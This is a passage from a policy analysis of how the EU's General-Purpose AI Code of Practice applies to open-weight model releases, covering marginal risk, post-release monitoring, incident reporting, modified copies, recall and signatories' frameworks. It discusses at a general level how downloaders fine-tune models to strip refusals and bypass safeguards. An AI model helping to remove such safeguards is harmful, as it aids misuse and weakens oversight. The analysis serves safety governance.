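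The security exemption could take effect quickly. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. If "inferior" meant a lower overall score, the Code would have stopped requiring protection for Claude Fable 5's weights after about five months. This is another reason to compare models risk by risk.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company may therefore have much more to secure than its public models suggest. Private models matter less to the marginal-risk argument, because most attackers cannot use them.

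### The marginal-risk argument

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk an open release adds beyond that from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The argument is that one more model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

Measure 4.1 does not contain this argument. A provider must decide whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, using risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. A model that can do what a tier describes has reached that tier, even if many other models can do the same. A comparison can also make the rules stricter. Under METR's template, a model is presumed to have reached the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it performs about as well on biology tests as certain 2025 models whose developers had already taken extra precautions.

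Appendix 2 shows that the drafters wrote comparisons with other models into the Code where they wanted them. Those comparisons only reduce outside checks and reporting, and they require a safe reference model. The marginal-risk argument applies equally when the existing models are dangerous, so on its own it is a poor reason for calling a risk acceptable.

A provider can still bring in other models when it analyses the risk:

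- Measure 3.1 lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather information. The provider must take what it gathers into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- The risk estimate under Measure 3.4 may depend on what attackers could do without the model. The Code describes the CBRN and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and a new model may not lower them much if similar ones are already available.
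- Appendix 1.3.3 lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk. A provider can argue here that an open release will help defenders, but it must weigh that against the help to malicious actors.

This could change the result in the invented cyber example. With the weights published, 160 attempts a year got past the safeguards, and the doubled estimate of 0.32 attacks a year exceeded the limit of 0.05. If an equally capable model is already downloadable and nine out of ten of these attackers would otherwise use it, the release accounts for only 16 attempts, the doubled estimate falls to 0.032, and the model passes. If only eight out of ten would use the other model, the doubled estimate is 0.064 and the model fails.

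The decision therefore depends on a guess about what attackers would otherwise do, and there is little evidence for any such guess. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A provider that uses such a guess should include the uncertainty in its safety margin.

The alternative must also be one that attackers can use. Moonshot AI defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing to stronger closed models, but the developers of those models still control access to them. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek would have been a better comparison, since it did slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on one hacking test. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's closed model on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, which suggests that its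 release did add to what attackers could do.

Some developers apply marginal risk even earlier, when they choose which risks to study. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, leaves out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. A signatory could not leave it out, because it must analyse all four specified risks for every model.

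### The ratchet objection

Critics of the marginal-risk argument worry that every open release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten releases in a row each add 0.04 attacks a year compared with the models before them. Each increase is below a limit of 0.05, but together they add 0.4 a year, eight times the limit. The baseline never drops, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

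In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing models with an appropriate base case. They warn that risk can keep growing if existing models are the base case, and they see this as a slippery slope for open-weight releases. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this growth in risk a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before making any comparison.

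Supporters of open release can reply that if nine similar models are already available, withholding a tenth would prevent very little harm and would deny researchers and companies its benefits. This is a good argument about one late release, but it works less well as a general rule because each of the nine earlier providers could have argued much the same.

They can also point out that open-weight models usually follow closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a model at the frontier may pose unfamiliar ones. But the gap is only about three months, which leaves little time to learn from closed models before similar open-weight models are released.

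The baseline can also improve as defenders adapt, because the same model becomes less useful to criminals if companies fix their software faster. That may happen over time, but attackers can exploit the delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser to locate the flaws and write working attacks before users had received the updates.

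The Code offers some protection against each open-weight release making the next one easier to justify. Risk tiers are based on what a model can do, so they don't change when a competitor publishes its weights, unless the provider rewrites its Framework. Measure 7.5 also requires the Model Report to explain whether a release materially changes the overall risk landscape, which should include any effect on what attackers can download.

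Appendix 2 is more ambiguous. If each similarly safe model could serve as the reference for the next, the small increases that the appendix lets providers disregard could add up. The conditions for a reference seem to prevent this, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment and a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it. The AI Office could settle the question by confirming this reading. Commitment 6 has no comparable protection, so each more capable open-weight release can exempt more models from its security requirements.

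*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the context of each release, not on precedent. Because developers of open-weight models will have less control after release, Z.AI and Concordia AI also want them to act at lower levels of measured capability than developers of closed models.

A provider that still wants to use marginal risk could measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in July 2025. In the example of the ten releases, the second would then fail, because the total increase would already be 0.08. But if competitors' releases had already used up the allowed increase, a company might have to withhold a model that adds almost no risk.

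## What remains possible after the weights are public

Whatever baseline a provider uses, its release decision remains open to revision. Under Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories keep testing and monitoring a model throughout its lifecycle, learn from serious incidents, and add safeguards if the results show they are needed. After publishing the weights, a provider can still do most of this assessment but has much less ability to act on the results.

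Testing is the easiest of these duties to keep up, because the provider still has the weights and can repeat its tests whenever better tools appear.

### Monitoring without the provider's servers

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release for signs that its risks may no longer be acceptable or that the Model Report needs an update. The Measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use.

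| Method in Measure 3.5 | Does it need the provider's servers? |
|---|---|
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs while preserving privacy | Yes, for the logs. Watermarks may help to trace some outputs from other people's copies. |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | Yes. The Code's example covers only models whose parameters are not public. |
| Collecting feedback from users | Partly. People who run their own copies have to volunteer it. |
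| Collecting information on breaches of the use restrictions | Partly. Outside its own service, the provider depends on reports. |
| Anonymous reporting channels | No |
| Incident reporting forms | No |
| Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws | No |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | No. Published weights make these easier. |
| Talking regularly with affected groups | No |
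| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | No |
| Supporting independent research on the model | No. Published weights make this easier. |

Seven of the eleven methods work without the provider's servers, but that count overstates how well open releases can be monitored. Server logs show directly what people ask a model to do, whereas most of the other methods depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A group that runs the model on its own computers to plan an attack will not report itself.

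Watching public repositories is probably the most useful method left to the provider. People who fine-tune a model often post the result with a description, so the provider can download the most popular altered copies and run its own tests on them. This could reveal that someone has removed the model's refusals or restored knowledge that the provider had filtered out of the training data. The provider would still miss copies that people keep private.

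Many companies that publish weights also sell access to the same model, and Measure 3.5 requires them to monitor it in any AI system they provide themselves. Logs from these services are useful, but they probably understate misuse because people who want to avoid detection can run a private copy instead.

The AI Office has encouraged signatories to study real-world use. It chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The group discussed monitoring at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained how analysing a model's use after deployment can support monitoring and complement pre-release tests. CADE reports no discussion of open-weight models, whose providers have the least evidence of this kind.

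The same meeting discussed "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' frameworks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these as covering cases where a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are deploying increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. There is more reason for caution with an open release because the provider cannot reverse it.

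When monitoring may stop is unclear. The glossary ends it at "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A provider might delete its upload and consider the model retired while cloud companies still sell access to copies. The wording does not limit "made available" to supply by the provider, so the safer reading is that monitoring continues as long as any company offers the model commercially. The duty to track serious incidents lasts longer because it covers the model's whole lifecycle, which the European Commission interprets as including use.

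### Access for outside evaluators

Unless a model is similarly safe or safer, Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before it answers;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

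The Measure lists public download as one way to give access. For the released version, this works well, and in some respects better than an API. Evaluators can read the full chain of thought, fine-tune the model and study its internals, and the provider cannot watch their tests or cut them off. But a free download is not always adequate, because few research groups could run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, on their own machines. A provider may therefore still have to offer hosted access or hardware.

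Publishing the ordinary version does not give evaluators a helpful-only version. They could remove the refusals themselves, but a clumsy attempt might also damage the model's abilities and make it look less dangerous than it is. The provider could publish the helpful-only version too, if its risks were acceptable. Otherwise it can provide access through an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies. Under the Measure, the provider can give fewer evaluators access to this version and apply stricter security. If the provider never made a version with fewer safeguards than the released one, the released model serves as both.

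Measure 3.5 also bars providers from retaliating against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the provider's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except when a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the findings would materially increase the systemic risk. The delay gives the provider of a closed model time to fix the flaw, but the provider of an open-weight model can fix only future versions, so the delay mainly helps if potential victims use it to prepare. An open-weight provider might also try to invoke the exception more often, since a published method for removing safeguards would work on existing copies indefinitely. The AI Office should be wary of that argument when the method is already easy to find.

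### Updating the Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Several of the examples in the Measure can occur without the provider doing anything:

- The model's capabilities have changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
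- People use the model differently or build it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The wording covers changes that the provider did not cause. If someone else posts a fine-tuned copy that is much better at hacking, or writes software that lets the original model work on longer tasks, the provider should reconsider its justification. An incident with another company's model can also count, so the provider needs to follow news about its competitors.

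A provider must send the AI Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip one if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. The fact that published weights never change is a weak reason to skip every routine update, because what the model can do also depends on the tools around it, and widely used altered versions probably count as part of the model. To rely on the exception, the provider would have to check what others have built.

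Measure 1.3 also requires the provider to reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective. An effective new fine-tuning attack could therefore force the provider to reconsider the rules for its next release, even if the provider can do nothing about the model it has already released.

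### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 sets out how signatories track and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
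| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Downloading published weights is not theft, but the theft of an unreleased version would still be an incident.

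For an open-weight model, the provider's main difficulty is finding out about serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1, signatories are to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make reporting easier for users, modifiers and companies that build on the model by informing them of any direct channels. A provider could put a contact address on the download page, next to the instructions for running the model.

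Explaining an incident is also hard. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the provider's response. Later reports must add a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. A closed provider can often find these details in its logs, but an open-weight provider may have to rely on what the police or the victim will share. Measure 9.2 allows for this by having signatories provide information to the best of their knowledge and record what is missing.

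An incident is "resolved" when the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If mitigating the risks meant eliminating them, an incident with an open-weight model might never be resolved, and the provider would have to keep reporting every four weeks indefinitely. A more workable reading requires the provider to have taken every useful step still open to it, such as helping defenders fix the flaw that the attackers used.

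Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the Commission's form for serious incident reports to 4 November 2025 and says its fields follow the Code. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is less useful here because, according to the law firm Freshfields, it applies only to high-risk AI systems.

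### Who is responsible for an altered copy

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute figure is only an "indicative criterion" for such a change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also stresses that factors other than compute could make a change significant.

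Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the model on as much text as the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used would take roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about one 17,000th of that amount, and removing refusals takes even less.

One could still argue that whoever removes a model's refusals becomes its provider. The Commission lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, and removing the refusals from a dangerous model could greatly increase the risk without changing its capabilities.

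The Commission seems unlikely to accept this argument. The threshold is meant for changes whose effects the original provider can't foresee, and any provider can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. The Commission also ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the upper tier, so it would be odd if removing them created a new model in that tier. It also acknowledges that few current modifications may meet its criterion, but many would if every copy with its refusals removed counted.

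Someone who significantly changes a model becomes a provider only if they also place it on the market in the course of a commercial activity. An anonymous hobbyist who posts a stripped copy for free probably doesn't meet this condition, while a company that sells access to an "uncensored" version is more likely to. Orrick suggests, based on the EU's general product guidance, that a company may also become the provider by marketing a modified model under its own name. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wording, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

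A modifier who became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55(1). Usually no modifier becomes the provider, and the guidelines do not explicitly state who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick infers that the original provider is. The firm also points out that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, and that the guidelines leave open whether one modifier's successive small changes add up. Once weights are public, it is also likely that many different people will each make a small change to the previous person's version, and none of them might ever reach the threshold.

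Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. It warns that such terms could make an open-source model lose its exemption under the Act. A model with systemic risk has no exemption to lose, so its provider could add a reporting duty to the licence without that legal disadvantage, although some users would object. People who remove a model's safeguards to commit crimes will ignore that duty, though honest companies might comply.

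The AI Office may have given more detail since. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office, in a list of answers, links responsibility to the level of modification and to "operational control over the resulting system". The original provider has no operational control over a copy someone else runs. If the Office gave that factor much weight, some altered copies could have nobody responsible for them as a provider.

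### A serious incident with a stranger's copy

Suppose a signatory publishes a model on 1 January. In March, someone removes its refusals and posts the result anonymously. On 1 July, a criminal group uses that copy to cause serious and irreversible disruption at a water company. In September, the police find the copy on a seized computer, and the signatory learns of this on the 10th.

The provider has until 12 September, more than ten weeks after the attack, to send its first report. Under the Commission's indicative test, the altered copy is not a new model, because the person who stripped it used too little compute. Even if the copy were no longer the provider's model, the original release would still be part of the chain of events, and a serious incident includes harm to which a model led only indirectly. If the provider doesn't report, probably nobody else will under Article 55, because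 neither the anonymous modifier nor the criminals are providers.

The incident is also a ground for updating the Model Report. The provider would first have to ask whether the attack depended on the model, since the group might have succeeded without it. If it did, suppose the provider's limit was 0.05 additional severe attacks a year, as in the earlier invented example. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one such attack in the first six months would be only about 2.5%. One incident does not prove that the provider's estimate was wrong, but the provider should now think it much more likely that the rate is above the limit.

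The attack does not by itself put the provider in breach of the Act. The AI Office would ask whether the provider's original justification accounted for copies with the refusals removed. If the provider had assumed that refusals would hold and never tried to remove them, its defence would be weak. If it had thoroughly tested a version without them and found little danger, the Office would find it harder to show a breach. Other laws, which the Commission's guidelines do not cover, determine whether the water company could sue anyone.

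### What withdrawal and recall can achieve

If the new assessment shows that the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The Code does not define these words, and the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for finished AI systems. In the Act, withdrawal means trying to stop further supply, and recall means trying to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it.

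A provider can partly withdraw published weights by deleting its own upload, asking hosting sites to remove copies and altered versions, and asking cloud companies to stop offering the model. Large companies would probably cooperate, if only to protect their reputations. Withdrawal would reduce casual use and stop the model from spreading into new products. The provider could speed this up by releasing a safer replacement that is just as useful.

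Recall is much less effective, because the provider can't delete copies from other people's computers and has no list of who has one. Changing the licence may not help either, since some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant rights irrevocably, and a criminal would ignore the change. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating.

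In the invented cyber example, 160 attempts a year got past the safeguards after publication, and the limit allowed 25. Withdrawing the weights would have to stop 135 of them, or 84%, to bring the risk back within the limit. That seems unlikely, because people determined to carry out a severe attack are also the most likely to keep a copy or look for another.

Withdrawal is still worth doing, but the provider may reduce the risk more by acting outside the model. It can warn likely victims, tell them the signs of an attack, and offer tools that find and fix the flaws the model exploits. If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider can't meet the standard in Measure 4.2, however willing it is. The AI Office can request a recall, but it would face the same practical limits.

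### Staged release

The Code's best answer to this problem is to delay publishing the weights. Its example of staged access in Measure 5.1 also includes limiting API access to vetted users and expanding access gradually based on monitoring. This lets the provider learn from real use while it can still change the model or decide not to publish it.

A staged release might go as follows:

1. The provider gives vetted users access through an API, including security teams who can use the model to fix flaws before attackers have it.
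2. It opens the API to the public, keeps logs, and gives outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards.
3. It checks what it has learned against the conditions in its Model Report under which the risks would stop being acceptable.
4. It carries out a new full assessment for an open release, with tests of how easily outsiders could retrain the model.
5. It publishes the weights if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise keeps the model behind the API.

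The delay also lets the provider test its safety margin. In the earlier example, a model could do five-hour hacking tasks, and the provider expected better tools to increase that length by half within a year. At a steady rate of growth, the model should manage tasks of about 6.1 hours after six months. If it can do seven-hour tasks by then, tools are improving faster than expected and the provider needs a larger margin before it publishes the weights.

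Releasing a model through an API before publishing its weights gives weaker evidence about fine-tuning. API users can't change the model freely, and those who intend serious harm may wait until they can download the weights. A period without incidents therefore shows only that the model is fairly safe behind an API. The provider still has to attack its own safeguards to learn what would happen after publication.

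The Code sets no minimum length for any stage, and competition will tend to shorten the delay. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about three months, so a provider that waited six months might publish a model that rivals had already overtaken. It would lose some users and prestige, and researchers who need the weights would have to wait. These drawbacks are temporary, however, and a provider that finds a serious problem during the delay can still keep the weights private.

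## What a provider gains by signing the Code

A provider that has assessed its model carefully, and perhaps delayed publishing the weights, still has to convince the AI Office that it has met its duties under Article 55(1) of the AI Act. Signing the Code gives it an agreed way to make its case. The legal effect of signing is fairly weak, though, and much of the practical value depends on how the AI Office uses its discretion.

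### The legal effect of relying on the Code

Under Article 55(2), a provider of a model with systemic risk can show compliance in these ways:

- It can follow a European harmonised standard, which gives it a "presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers the duties in question.
- It can rely on a code of practice, but only until a harmonised standard comes out.
- If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

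European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. When a company meets one, the authorities must assume it complies with the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise. No harmonised standard appears to cover Article 55 yet.

A signatory can offer its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, and the AI Office decides how much that evidence is worth. Signing does not create a presumption of compliance. The Code's first objective, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, with the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence".

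Suppose a provider publishes a model's weights and the Office thinks its safety margin was too small. If a harmonised standard had set the size of the margin and the provider had met it, the Office would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Under the Code, the Office can argue either that the margin was not "appropriate", so the provider did not follow Measure 4.1, or that the provider followed every Measure and still breached Article 55(1).

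Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, even though the 2026 omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The natural reading is that a code now counts as approved once the Commission has found it adequate, and the Commission treats the Code that way.

### Signing, adhering and complying

A provider signs by sending the AI Office a form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign it. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. If the Code changes, the Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a signature covers only the version signed.

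Adhering to the Code means doing what its Measures require, which is different from complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code state that the Code "does not impose obligations". The Commission can therefore fine a provider for breaching the Act, but not merely for breaking a commitment in the Code.

A signatory can fail to adhere to the Code and still comply with the Act. For example, Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while Article 55(1) requires a report "without undue delay". A signatory that takes eight days has missed the Code's deadline, but the Office would still have to decide whether the delay was undue. But a signatory that publishes weights without ever testing what fine-tuning could do to the model has ignored Appendix 3 of the Code and probably breached the Act as well, because Article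 55(1) itself requires adversarial testing.

A provider can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the duties in the chapters it left out.

### The adequacy assessment

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that the Commission left a separate assessment to the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board also found the Code adequate.

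Both assessments were about the text of the Code. They let a provider use it to demonstrate compliance, but they don't confirm that any particular signatory follows it or that any particular model's risks are acceptable. They also aren't permanent, because the Office will review the Code at least every two years. A future version could say more about how well safeguards must hold up once the weights are public.

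### What the Commission offers signatories

The European Commission promises signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". It lists these benefits in its guidelines and its answers on signing:

- It will focus its supervision on whether they adhere to the Code.
- It will trust them more, because they are open about the measures they take.
- It will take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

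If the supervision works as described, the Office will start by checking a signatory's Framework and Model Report against the Measures. The signatory won't have to explain an unfamiliar compliance system, and it can expect fewer requests for information and model access than a provider that hasn't signed the Code.

Being trusted by the AI Office has at least one concrete benefit, since only a signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit its full Model Report late.

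Signing the Code could reduce a provider's fines because Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in a code of practice. When the Commission endorsed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Act doesn't specify a discount. For a provider with an annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, so a one-fifth reduction, for example, would save it at most €3 million. The Act also contains no rule that a commitment counts in a provider's favour if the provider broke it.

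### What the first year's goodwill amounted to

The Commission also promised signatories some leniency in the first year, from August 2025. Its *General FAQ* said that if a signatory did not implement everything at once, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider it to have broken its commitments. In its other set of answers, the Commission made a stronger promise that the Office would not reproach such signatories for violating the Act. According to those answers, this leniency would end on 2 August 2026, when the Commission would start enforcing full compliance, with fines.

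This promise was worth less than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine any provider during that year, signatory or not. Signatories mainly gained closer cooperation with the Office. They may also have gained some protection against later fines for what they did that year, although nobody has tested this yet.

Open-weight providers probably gained the least, because the Commission's example of a commitment that takes time to implement was cybersecurity (Commitment 6), and that commitment stops applying to a model once its weights are public.

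Supervision has since become more formal. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes it as "very cooperative" before August 2026, based on his firm's work representing providers. On 24 August, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler concludes that the Office expects providers to have used the first year to prepare. There is little public evidence so far on whether supervision is easier for signatories.

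Just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 31 July 2026).

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 names. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

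xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

For most of these companies, signing probably has little to do with systemic risk. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models limit their adherence to the ordinary duties, though they may sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily. The list of signatories does not show which companies have a systemic-risk model. Meta and the main Chinese developers of open-weight models are not on it.

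Many more organisations have signed a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content. It had about 190 signatories by August 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That code covers the marking and labelling of AI output and has no rules on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What signatories publish about their decisions

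Signatories that publish weights include Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, along with IBM, Pleias and LINAGORA, whose open models are mostly much smaller.

The AI Office receives every signatory's full Framework and a Model Report for each covered model. The public sees much less, because Commitment 10 requires signatories to publish summaries only "as necessary". A company that has published no explanation may therefore still have given the Office a good one.

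The published frameworks also tend to be older than the companies' current models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the frameworks with the Code, dates OpenAI's to April 2025, three months before the Code came out, xAI's to August 2025, and Google DeepMind's to September 2025.

### Mistral AI

Mistral, the European signatory best known for open weights, appears to have published no Framework. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 it promised to publish a safety policy, but it was not among the twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found with published policies in December 2025.

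On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. The model has one trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral advertised it as state-of-the-art among open models for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity.

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026) presented the release as giving companies more control over their own cybersecurity.

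It is unclear whether the Safety and Security chapter covers Mistral Large 4. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that uses 49 billion parameters at a time, as this one does, reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the threshold.

Mistral's preview of about three weeks was a form of staged access, but it left little time to learn from how people used the model. The downloadable version also differs from the one Mistral previewed. If the chapter does apply, Measure 7.6 would have required Mistral to finish a new full assessment of the changed model before publishing it. Skills in cyber defence overlap heavily with skills in attack, so higher scores would be a reason to reassess the cyber risk tier. Mistral may have done all of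 this, but the public can't tell.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has given the fullest public justification for an open release, based mainly on its finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below its "High" threshold. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the released weights and that it could not then revoke access or add safeguards.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because existing open models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. This is a marginal-risk argument, which the Code allows only as part of the risk estimate. The test against OpenAI's own threshold fits Measure 4.1 much better.

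OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the company deploys a model that crosses the High threshold. Under the framework, releasing a model's weights is a change that can call for a new assessment. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

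Google's reasoning about its open-weight Gemma models is similar but shorter. In its 2024 report on the first Gemma models, Google acknowledged that publishing weights is irreversible and that the harms of open models are not yet well understood. It still expected a negligible effect on overall risk, because people already had access to more capable systems. For Gemma 3, in 2025, Google added that, based on multiple-choice tests, the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats appeared low.

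Google DeepMind's framework defines its critical levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". That wording suits open releases well because it focuses on what a model can do once its safeguards are gone.

Neither company's explanation shows how the Code works for an open-weight model in the upper tier, because the models they released were probably below it. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train the larger gpt-oss model. Even at the chips' full advertised speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, needed roughly 2.3 × 10^24. Both companies could argue that their models were too weak to be very dangerous, which will be harder to argue for a model near the frontier.

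### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere

xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after the model first came out. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it is probably in the upper tier. Because the model was already on the market before August 2025, xAI should have until August 2027 to comply.

xAI's framework of the same month relies heavily on safeguards that a downloader can avoid. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists its measures against malicious use as safety training, system prompts (standing instructions that the company gives the model), and filters on inputs and outputs. Only the safety training comes with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it.

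The framework's acceptance criterion has the same weakness. It allows xAI to deploy a system that answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. A model could meet that limit by refusing, even if it were capable of answering every query. The criterion therefore measures how often the model refuses, whereas Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities. For an open release, xAI would need to repeat the test on a version fine-tuned to remove the refusals.

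Microsoft, which publishes the weights of its small Phi models, has a related problem in its risk levels. According to METR, Microsoft's framework rates a model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as low if the model "does not respond to queries" about such attacks or gives only public information. A capable model could therefore be rated low-risk because it refused every question. Microsoft also commits to bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should solve the problem if the testers remove the refusals first.

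In its framework, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. The rule applies equally to models on Amazon's servers and models that anyone can download, like Amazon Ergo. As with Measure 5.1, what the rule requires depends on what counts as appropriate.

Cohere publishes the weights of some models for non-commercial use, and its framework has no capability thresholds. If it released a model with systemic risk, it would have to add thresholds, because the Code requires tiers for the four specified risks.

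Most of these frameworks indirectly limit open release. METR found that companies generally promise to protect a model's weights more strongly against theft as the model approaches a dangerous threshold. A company that guards its weights because a thief could do great harm with them can't consistently give the same weights to everyone. This limit works only if the company sets a sensible threshold, and it would be clearer if the frameworks stated it outright.

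### Whether signing is worth it for an open-weight provider

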